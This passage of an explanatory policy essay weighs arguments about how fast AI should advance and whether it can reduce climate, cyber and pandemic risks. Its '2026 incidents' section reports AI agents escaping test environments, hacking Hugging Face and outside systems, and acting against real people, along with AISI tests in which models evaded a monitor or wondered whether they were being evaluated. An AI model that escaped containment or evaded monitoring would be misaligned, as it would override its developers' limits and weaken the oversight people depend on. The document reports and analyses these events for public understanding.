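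Maximin also gives no clear answer if humanity could die out even without superintelligence, perhaps in an engineered pandemic. The worst case would then be extinction whether or not superintelligence is built. The choice would depend on which path is more likely to end that way, so someone would still have to estimate the probabilities.

### The incidents of 2026

Writers who urge caution used to rely mostly on theory, but in 2026 they could also cite what AI systems had done in companies' own tests. After its agents hacked into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes the pause to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. When OpenAI published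 this account in August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

On September 20 another OpenAI model got out of its test environment. While working on a search task, it found a gap in the network filters and used it to reach a public chatbot on the internet. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones. A kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

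Other organisations had similar trouble. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had got out of the test environment. Two of the companies whose systems they reached did not notice until Anthropic told them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* also mentions Meta among the organisations with similar trouble. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and has since resumed most of its testing.

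These incidents show that current agents sometimes break out of their limits to complete a task, and that skilled organisations have failed to contain them. They do not show that any agent wanted to survive or to harm humanity. Some test environments also had faults that made escape easier. In *Some of All Fears*, Andrew Sharp (2026) considers anxiety about AI rational but calls the public alarm of early September absurd and irresponsible. He is right that a break-in at a website is far from extinction. The incidents still support one step in the argument about misalignment, since the agents pursued their tasks by means their developers had not intended.

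The Hugging Face agents were at least easy to study. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes how they exchanged tens of thousands of messages about what they were doing. They also often wrote out their reasoning. Investigators of future incidents may have less to read. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported AISI's finding that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

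*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives some of the results. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. AISI also told models to try to escape from a simulated test environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, even though AISI was testing a version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

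AISI still finds monitoring useful, and its tests do not measure how often models hide things in ordinary use. The results matter mainly because optimists expect small failures to warn people of large ones, which can help only if people notice the small failures. In 96% of runs in another AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Häggström argued earlier in the year that a misaligned superintelligence would conceal its abilities if it knew that people were watching. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety when a model suspects that it is being tested, though the AISI test does not show that Claude Mythos 5.2 was concealing anything.

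### Licences, pauses and bans

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it trains or releases a powerful model. This suits people who think regulators can recognise a dangerous model in advance. Amodei's June proposal puts less of a burden on companies than licensing does, because the government would need to find an unacceptable risk to block a model, whereas a licence applicant has to show that its model is safe enough. Bengio favours broad legal principles that a regulator can adapt, as in aviation, because detailed rules would soon be out of date. Governments can also act case by case. In June the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

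OpenAI now supports a version of a conditional pause, in which work stops until developers meet a stated condition. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. The company later proposed that all leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards at each new level of ability, starting with how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify the level or explain how a developer would pass. Without those details, a company could set its own test and so decide when the pause ends.

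The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, went further in October 2025 with a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. Bengio signed the statement. The first condition responds to the problem of misalignment, and the second resembles Häggström's demand for consent. Yudkowsky and Soares want much tighter controls, and suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

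Countries would need a way to check that others were obeying such a ban. Bengio notes that software is easy to hide, but that only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could require chips that run only approved programs. This would stop working if researchers found a way to train powerful AI with far less computing power, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares also want to forbid research into better algorithms. A ban on superintelligence alone would not affect AlphaFold and similar tools, but limits on chips and algorithms could slow the development of medical tools too. The stricter ban is therefore easier to enforce, but more people might die because cures are delayed.

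## Two positions that reject the choice between fast and slow

The limits Yudkowsky and Soares want on chips and algorithms would slow both useful and dangerous systems. Some people would rather set a different pace for each technology. Others think optimists and pessimists both exaggerate how quickly AI can change the world.

### Choosing what to speed up

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom named the first idea differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He thought nobody could reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence which technologies arrive first. In biology, he wanted faster work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and slower work on the agents used in biological weapons. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*,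 thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. He compares a ban to a lock, which is worth having even though it will not stop a determined burglar.

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for governments, research funders and companies. People trying to make innovation responsible mostly assess one technology at a time, but one technology can make another less dangerous or replace it at lower risk. The paper's precedent is low-emission energy, which governments have favoured over more damaging fuels that do the same job.

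Indoor air cleaning shows why it matters which technology arrives first. Suppose a widely available program for designing pathogens creates a 2% chance each year that someone releases an airborne virus. In ordinary buildings, each infected person infects three others on average. If the attacker infects 100 people, the tenth round of infection alone adds about 5.9 million cases. If good filters and ventilation are already in place and prevent 70% of infections, each person infects 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak dies out after about 1,000 cases.

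Suppose also that it takes ten years to install the filters. If the program appears at the start of that period, the chance of an attack before everyone has protection is about 18%. If it appears at the end, an attack can cause only a small outbreak. The world ends up with the same two technologies either way. Either delaying the program by five years or installing the filters in half the time would cut the 18% to about 10%. Doing both would mean that everyone had protection by the time the program appeared. The advantage of faster installation is that vaccine designers do not have to wait for the program. The example is simplified, and an attacker who knew about the filters might choose a virus that spreads by touch.

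### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularized a version of this idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm, and points out that gains in life expectancy over the past century far outweigh the losses from the world wars. But he thinks progress needs deliberate direction. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels improved because concern about the climate led governments and companies to fund research. He also considers AI different from other technologies because it may become a new kind of mind that surpasses humans.

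Buterin worries about concentrated power as well as AI itself. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse to obey. With robot armies and automated surveillance, a very small group might control a country indefinitely. His programme, defensive acceleration or d/acc, would therefore speed up technologies that favour defence and do not concentrate power. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), he imagines a pandemic in 2042. Filters in most buildings already slow the virus, and pocket devices detect it in the air. About 60% of people put on masks when their device beeps and stay at home when they test positive, and this is enough to end the outbreak within two months.

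Such defences often lack paying customers. A restaurant owner who filters the air also protects everyone her customers meet afterwards, but those people pay her nothing. Buterin wants new ways to fund these defences because he does not want a few companies or governments to control them.

AI safety researchers objected that superintelligence might be only a few years away, which would leave no time to build all this. Buterin found this the most compelling objection he had received, and he asked which rules he would support if the danger were high and five years away. His first choice was liability, meaning that people could sue for the damage an AI system causes. He thought more specific rules quickly go out of date. For example, a California bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million.

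He would hold users liable where possible, because they decide what to do with a system. He would also hold liable the companies that build it or offer it as a service, because many users could not pay for a catastrophe. If an AI takes over someone's equipment and goes on to cause a catastrophe, he suggests making the equipment's owner liable too. Under this rule, if the agents that broke into Hugging Face had used its servers to cause a catastrophe, Hugging Face would have had to pay, even though it was a victim. The rule would give every owner of a large computer network a strong reason to secure it, though it seems harsh.

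Lawsuits do little to restrain armies, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. If liability proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips, but not laptops or phones, would contain a component that stops them unless three international bodies all sign an authorisation each week. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so a government could not quietly exempt its own army. Developers could work as usual until an emergency, so the proposal is much milder than the permanent limits Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

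The scheme has weaknesses. Any one of the three bodies could halt most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, so the scheme would concentrate power in a programme meant to disperse it. Chips already in use would lack the component, so countries would have to agree on the scheme years before they needed it. Buterin calls both proposals stopgaps because he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop in five years.

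### Can anyone choose well?

People often disagree about which technologies are protective. Nielsen notes that a missile shield looks defensive but may encourage the country behind it to strike first. Some well-informed people have told him that devices connecting brains to computers are obviously protective, and others that they are obviously dangerous. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening, because it could help with other dangers. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way now.

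Nielsen concludes that independent evaluators should keep reassessing such judgements. Some cases are easy, such as flame-retardant building materials and probably air filters. General AI models are harder, because one model can help with both defence and attack. The principle is therefore more useful for deciding whether a government should pay for air filters than for deciding whether a company should release its next model.

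When the same capability can be used for both attack and defense, its makers can still control who gets it first. For instance, the company that built the virus predictor could give it to vaccine designers a few months before anyone else. How much this helps depends on how fast defenders can act. A software company may be able to fix a flaw within days, but no city could refit all its buildings in a few months.

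Defences may also come too late. Buterin writes that one generation of technology often causes a problem and the next fixes it, as with smog, acid rain and the ozone hole. People lived with those problems for years while they looked for remedies, but they might not have that time with a misaligned superintelligence. Buterin's answer is the ability to halt computing, which amounts to accepting that some things have to slow down. Bostrom's original definition likewise included delaying dangerous technologies. Choosing among technologies therefore avoids setting a single speed for everything, but people still have to decide how fast the most capable AI should advance.

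### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the choice between fast and slow matters as much as both camps think. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, so they expect it to bring great changes, but over decades. They distinguish what AI can do from its diffusion, meaning its adoption by people and organisations. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers.

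Diffusion is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and a doctor who has done that hardly needs the prediction. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt new systems slowly, however capable the systems are. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the compressed century of medical progress that Amodei predicts will take much longer, but people will have more time to notice and correct dangerous mistakes.

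Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests. A request for a persuasive email does not reveal whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords, so a model that refuses would deny honest businesses a useful tool, while one that agrees may help a thief. Spam filters and browser warnings can stop a fraudulent message no matter who wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose most attempts to restrict who can get powerful AI, such as licences and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread, and that a society that relied on such restrictions would be unprepared if someone stole or leaked a model.

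Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their advice could be dangerous if they are wrong about superintelligence. Open models let more people study AI and defend against it, but they would also make a superintelligence harder to contain. The two still favour cautious steps towards openness, provided that governments prepare to change course.

Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about legitimacy. They hold that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the risk may turn out to be zero. Häggström's demand for consent rests on a similar idea about legitimacy but leads to the opposite conclusion. If the danger is real, he has the better argument, because a restriction, unlike a catastrophe, can be reversed.

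### How the view has fared in 2026

Their forecast about jobs has held up fairly well. In May they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Thompson agreed with them about work, since American unemployment was below 5% and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. He disagreed about danger, and they conceded that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse. A criminal can use a new capability at once, without waiting for an organisation to change its habits.

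Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience rests on the offence-defence balance. They point out that automated tools for finding software faults have far outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone can download these tools, and they have become a standard part of defence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may upset the balance for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly prepared. They think restricting access would gain at most a few months, because openly available models are only a few months behind the best ones. Even that could be valuable if defenders used the time to repair the most serious faults.

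The Hugging Face break-in counts against another part of the 2025 essay, in which Narayanan and Kapoor argued that organisations would trust an AI system with important decisions only after it had proved reliable in lesser ones. Nobody had entrusted Hugging Face's computers to OpenAI's agents, which broke in. Caution about adopting AI does not protect an organisation from somebody else's agents. A licence for releasing models would not have prevented the incident either, because the agents were running in OpenAI's own tests. Better security at Hugging Face might have prevented it, which supports the argument for resilience.

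Progress in mathematics is a harder test for the 2025 essay, which predicted that AI would leave people far behind in relatively few intellectual tasks, as it has in chess. Research mathematics now looks like one of those tasks. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. The essay also described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest, a judgement that is now out of date.

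*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky comparing the proof to a private company's announcement that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to 90%, so the material would not be an immediate danger, but Yudkowsky fears that the same process could soon lead to a threat of extinction. He thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI.

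In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published ten days before the proof, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) draw a distinction that partly answers him. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. A formal proof is about as easy to check as any result can be, while a plan to reorganise a hospital may take years to judge.

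AI research lies somewhere between the two. Choosing a good question is open-ended, but researchers can quickly measure whether a change in training makes a model better. The gap may therefore slow AI's improvement of itself less than it slows AI's use in hospitals. Narayanan (2026) allows for this in *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he defends the framework only until a sharp break, such as AI rapidly improving itself. The Riemann proof makes such a break more plausible, which weakens the case for treating AI as normal in the long run, but it does not show that the break has come.

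*AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that AI belongs in the same class as earlier inventions, arguing that its gradual effects so far do not establish this. But it suggests that they may still be right to oppose slowing down, because a country facing hostile users of such a powerful technology needs strong defences.

### Present harms

AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group based in Berlin, and the AI Now Institute in New York argued in 2025 that talk of AI bringing salvation or doom draws attention away from accountability for the systems people already use. If a city's fraud-detection system wrongly stops benefit payments to several hundred families, they need someone to explain the decision, correct it and compensate them. A council that spends its time debating whether AI will cure cancer or kill everyone may never decide who is responsible for doing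 so.

Amber Sinha's *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) made a similar complaint after President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha argues that panic about rogue machines and utopian hype both misdirect public concern and make sound law harder to write. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that present harms deserve more attention, and would give inequality, job losses and surveillance priority over AI takeover. A review on the legal site Jotwell adds that their essay's argument against drastic measures does not apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

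In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw people's concern away from AI's immediate harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms. Participants remained much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

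This is good evidence against the idea that one fear pushes out the other in people's minds. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings has to divide them between topics, while a voter can worry about both at once. A few headlines also cannot reproduce years of news coverage. The complaint about distraction may therefore still be true of legislators and journalists, but its supporters need evidence about how those people spend their time.

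### Rules with wide support

Narayanan and Kapoor want developers of high-stakes systems to disclose information about those systems and report harmful incidents. They also want legal protection for whistleblowers and safety researchers. They expect these measures to help whichever forecast is right. Amodei also wants disclosure and incident reports, and many cautious people support such rules, though they consider them far too weak. Screening synthetic DNA orders should also appeal widely, because it can stop someone from making a dangerous virus whether or not AI helped design it.

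On medicine, too, there is some agreement. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who only point out that clinical trials are slow, and want to know how regulators could make drug testing faster, which is close to what Amodei asks of drug agencies. On liability, Buterin is closer to Thierer and Pinker than are Narayanan and Kapoor, who worry that courts will struggle to establish what caused a harm and that the threat of lawsuits will discourage useful work.

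The main disagreement is about the power to stop a model. Amodei would let the government block one that fails independent tests, and Buterin would keep a worldwide halt in reserve. Narayanan and Kapoor see some value in testing before release if it gives defenders time to prepare, but they fear that requiring approval for every model would lead to permanent government control over what people may build and publish.

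In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, audits or protection for safety research, even though both sides accept such rules. They blame the weakness of ordinary government. Making hospitals and power grids secure takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president needs none of these to order a few AI companies to hold back their models.

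## Whether AI can reduce climate change

A well-known argument for building AI faster also starts from weak government. At an AI summit in October 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that countries would miss their climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it". He admitted that AI's energy needs would be a problem but said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it", as ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway* reported. Elsayed-Ali (2025) pairs the remark with a September 2024 essay in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, looked forward to "fixing the climate".

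Climate change is a good test of the hope that AI can reduce global threats, because researchers can estimate, in tonnes of carbon dioxide, both how much AI could cut emissions and how much it adds to them. They have no comparable way to estimate how AI affects the risk of nuclear war.

Schmidt's argument has four premises:

1. Countries will miss their climate goals whatever they do about AI.
2. Saving energy cannot make up for what AI will use. According to Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals*, he said AI's "enormous needs" would swamp such efforts.
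3. AI will cut emissions by more than it adds.
4. Constraining AI would delay those cuts.

Countries may well miss their climate goals, but that is a poor reason to stop trying. Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the warming, so missing a target narrowly is better than missing it widely. If countries eased off because they expected AI to fix the climate later, that would be moral hazard. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, points out that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI companies and asks whether AI is valuable enough to justify the bet. Schmidt's stake is a reason to check his premises carefully, the most important being the two about what AI would do for emissions.

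### How AI could cut emissions

A grid operator has to match supply to demand at every moment, which is harder with wind and solar power because their output depends on the weather. Suppose the forecast for tomorrow is 1,000 megawatts of wind power, but it could be 200 megawatts too high. The operator keeps 200 megawatts of gas power running in reserve. If AI halves the error in the forecast, 100 megawatts is enough, and the plants burn less gas.

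AI can also get more out of existing power lines by using sensor data to work out how much power each line can carry safely. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates in *Energy and AI* (2025) that such tools could add up to 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity without new lines, which is more than the expected growth in data centres' power needs up to 2030.

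In buildings and industry, the gains come from many small adjustments. According to the IEA's *AI and climate change*, better control of heating and air conditioning can save around 10% of a building's energy. A better fuel mix can raise energy efficiency by more than 2% in cement production, and better routes and driving can raise it by 5–10% in transport. AI can also find methane leaks in satellite data so that oil and gas companies can repair them sooner.

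The largest gains might come from new materials. Researchers have made only 0.01% of the possible next-generation solar materials. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Google DeepMind's GNoME, a program that predicted more than two million crystal structures, over 45 times as many as scientists had identified before. But a laboratory still has to make a promising material and check that it will last for decades on a roof, and a manufacturer has to find a cheap way to produce it. The IEA says new energy technologies often take decades to develop, and that bringing them to market is often harder than discovering them.

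### Estimates of the savings

The IEA estimated in 2025 that widespread use of existing AI tools could prevent 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2035, or about 5% of energy-related emissions. The estimate covers energy-consuming sectors, such as industry, transport and buildings, and excludes any breakthroughs AI may bring.

Stern and colleagues estimate that AI could cut emissions from power, meat and dairy, and cars and other light vehicles by 3,200 to 5,400 million tonnes a year by 2035. They count other greenhouse gases as well as carbon dioxide. The two estimates overlap little, so neither confirms the other.

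Stern and colleagues rated how affordable, attractive and accessible each technology would be in 2035, with and without AI's help. They converted the ratings into market shares based on how similar technologies had spread in the past. For example, they assume that AI will find proteins that improve the taste and texture of meat and dairy substitutes, raising the substitutes' market share from 8–14% to 18–33%. If AI also makes them as cheap as meat and dairy, the share reaches 27–50%. These substitutes account for more than half of the highest estimate, so that estimate depends heavily on a guess about what people will want to eat.

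The estimate for power, 1,800 million tonnes, assumes that AI can raise the output of solar and wind installations by up to 20%. Better forecasts do not increase the wind or sunlight available, so much of this gain would have to come from wasting less power. Eliminating that waste would raise a grid's output by 20% only if the grid had been wasting a sixth of its solar and wind power. Stern and colleagues also leave out rebound effects, in which people use more of something because it has become more efficient, and their data are not public. But they cover only three sectors and ignore how a change in one might speed up change in another, so their total could also be too low.

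### What data centres use

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), which projects 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. Schmidt expected companies to save energy to avoid large power bills, and the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. But people use AI more, and for harder work. Making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres therefore grew by 50% in 2025.

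In its 2025 analysis, the IEA put data centres' emissions from electricity at 180 million tonnes a year, about 0.5% of the world's emissions from burning fuel. That total includes emissions from work unrelated to AI. The IEA now expects about 350 million tonnes in 2035. Stern and colleagues allow for 400 to 1,600 million tonnes, partly because they assume that electricity will not become cleaner.

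Company reports show how fast emissions are growing during the AI boom. Holmberg (2026), in *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom*, reports that Amazon's emissions rose by 18% in 2025 to about 81 million tonnes, and Google's by 16% to 18.8 million. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) gives Google's increase as 18% and its rise in electricity use as 37%. Google's emissions from electricity fell by 3%, and most of the increase came from making chips, servers and other hardware. The IEA's figures for data centres cover only electricity, so they leave out the fastest-growing part of Google's footprint.

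### Why the subtraction misleads

On the IEA's figures, AI could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, while data centres would emit 350 million tonnes. The net saving would be 1,050 million tonnes, about 3% of current global emissions from burning fuel.

However, data centres are already producing emissions, while most of the savings depend on AI tools that factories, landlords and grid companies have yet to install. Many of them lack the necessary data, skills or equipment, and the IEA sees "no momentum" that would ensure adoption. If these organisations achieved only a quarter of the possible savings, the net benefit would be zero.

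Savings are also harder to measure, because someone has to estimate what would have happened without AI. Ketan Joshi, a clean-energy analyst, gives an example in *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026). Google wrote in 2025 that its mapping tool for rooftop solar panels would help partners cut emissions by 6 million tonnes. Joshi found in the footnotes that this was the total saving from the panels. If nine in ten of the owners would have installed panels anyway, the tool saved only 0.6 million tonnes. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* includes the tool among nine products that "enabled" reductions of 41 million tonnes in 2025. That is more than twice the company's own emissions, but it would be a mistake to treat these reductions as cancelling those emissions.

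Rebound effects can shrink the savings from AI. If AI cuts a delivery company's fuel use per trip by 8%, the company may lower its prices and make 5% more trips, so its total fuel use falls by only about 3%. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, think that economic growth could cancel the gains. They note that over 80% of studies describe AI's effect on the environment as positive, but most of these look at particular uses and neglect the wider effects.

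The IEA's 2026 update gives some support to this worry. It estimates that known uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035, while economic growth due to AI could raise energy demand by 1–4%. Emissions would not necessarily rise by as much, because the extra energy might be clean. But this growth, which the subtraction ignores, could matter more for the climate than the data centres do.

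### Older tools and large models

Joshi also audited 154 claims that AI helps the climate, from eight sources that included the IEA, Stern and colleagues, Microsoft and Google. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing. Outside this sample, Google had for years repeated the claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030. Joshi traced that claim to a blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had extrapolated from its experience with clients.

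Joshi acknowledges in *NEW REPORT* (2026) that campaign groups including Friends of the Earth U.S. supported the audit. He has published his data, so others can check his coding. A claim without an academic citation may still be true, and he accepts that some of the tools have measurably reduced emissions. But the audit shows that companies and official bodies often repeat these claims without good evidence.

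Joshi also found something more important for Schmidt's argument: 97% of the 154 claims were about what he calls traditional AI, mostly older machine-learning tools that predict wind or recognise objects in images. Only four were about general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Yet Joshi cites scenarios in which generative AI, which produces text, images and video, uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. He quotes David Rolnick, who researches machine learning and climate change and concludes that people can have the AI that helps the climate without the AI that uses so much energy.

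If that is right, a government could limit the largest models without losing most of the emissions reductions that researchers have counted. For example, wind forecasts would keep improving even if OpenAI had to wait a year before training its next model.

Schmidt was betting on future AI, however, and the audited claims date from 2023 to 2025. Large models have since become much better at research, and might help to find a cheap battery or a way of making cement without emissions. If such a discovery would eventually cut emissions by 1,000 million tonnes a year, a rule that delayed it by one year would add that amount to the world's total emissions. That is nearly three times what the IEA expects data centres to emit in 2035. As with new drugs, the delay would do much less harm if laboratories already had more candidates than they could test. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much such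 discoveries would cut emissions, so the benefit could be very large or very small.

### Whether the obstacle is political

Solar panels, wind turbines and electric cars already exist, and countries could use many more of them. Building a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, and a better solar panel would not shorten that. Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources, but Stern and colleagues report that it received less than 2% of clean energy investment in 2023. Schmidt attributes the missed goals to people not being organised to meet them. That would be a political failure, and it is not obvious how more capable AI would correct it.

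The objection is partly right, but some of the necessary technology does not yet exist in usable form. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that a large part of the emissions reductions needed to reach net zero by 2050 will come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. Technology can also avoid a political obstacle. If AI lets an existing power line carry more electricity, nobody has to win a planning dispute over a new one. Stern and colleagues suggest that AI could also help investors judge the risks of projects in poorer countries, which might make loans cheaper there.

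Cheaper technology can also change climate politics, as solar power has shown. When it was expensive, a politician who supported it had to ask voters to pay more for the sake of the climate. Now a farmer who does not believe in climate change may install panels to save money. Once many people own panels or earn a living installing them, they have a reason to vote against politicians who would make solar power harder to use.

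However, solar power advanced partly because of research funding, which Buterin attributes to concern about the climate, so its progress gives little reason to wait for an invention. It also leaves less for AI to do. Stern and colleagues expect AI to have very little effect on how many solar panels and wind turbines people install, because these are already cheap and attractive.

AI would have to bring down the price of things that are still expensive, such as the batteries in electric cars. Even then, some measures would never pay for themselves. Capturing a cement factory's carbon dioxide will always cost more than letting it escape, so the owner needs a law, a tax or a subsidy to make capture worthwhile. The IEA expects energy policy and energy technology to affect demand much more than any growth due to AI.

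### What kind of constraint

Some people who expect AI to help the climate favour constraints on it, unlike Schmidt. Stern and colleagues, despite their high estimate, think it risky to let markets decide how people use AI. They want governments to steer it towards uses that cut emissions and to regulate its environmental footprint. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) goes further, calling for an environmental assessment before a company releases a model or greatly expands its infrastructure, and for independent bodies to check the figures that companies now report themselves.

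A government could require new data centres to run on clean power, which seems a more direct way to deal with about 1% of the world's emissions than an assessment before every AI release. This might slow construction, since some American developers are turning to on-site gas plants to avoid long waits for grid connections. But companies could still build any model they could power cleanly, including one that might lead to a better battery.

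## Whether AI makes pandemics, cyberattacks and nuclear war less likely

Bioterrorists, hackers and hostile armies try to get past the defences against them, and they can use AI too. AI will therefore reduce the danger they pose only if it helps defenders more than attackers. The best evidence so far comes from cyberattacks, because attackers and defenders both used AI heavily in 2026. There is less evidence about pandemics, and most claims about nuclear war rest on argument alone.

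### What decides which side gains

The offence-defence balance can mean how much each side has to spend, how much damage attacks do or how difficult they are. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, thinks it is more useful to ask how AI shifts the balance than which side has the advantage. For example, hospitals might still lose to hackers more often than they win, but be safer than they were before AI.

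AI could increase the number of cyberattacks by making them cheaper, because attackers choose targets that are worth the effort. If a skilled hacker needs a week to break into a dentist's computers, criminals will go after banks instead. The dentist becomes worth attacking if an AI agent can do it overnight for $20, even though her computers are no weaker. AI could have this effect without finding any new software flaws, since there were already more than attackers had the capacity to exploit, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025).

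Defenders cannot fix a software flaw that only an attacker knows about, but telling them about it usually tells other attackers too. When a company releases a fix, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program, find the flaw, and attack anyone who has not yet installed the new one. Defenders therefore have the advantage only if they install the fix before attackers work out how to exploit the flaw.

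Some defences also have to be in place almost everywhere. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than a comprehensive defence. If 99% of a country's 1,000 hospitals install a security fix within a week, ten are still exposed to a criminal willing to attack any of them. Vaccines and air filters, however, can end an outbreak without preventing every infection.

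Having better AI than the attacker does not always protect the defender. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

### Pandemics

A natural outbreak has no attacker behind it, so AI that helps doctors is close to a pure gain. It could help them notice the outbreak sooner, for instance by spotting an unusual cluster of illnesses in hospital records. If cases double every five days, noticing an outbreak 20 days earlier means there are one sixteenth as many cases to deal with.

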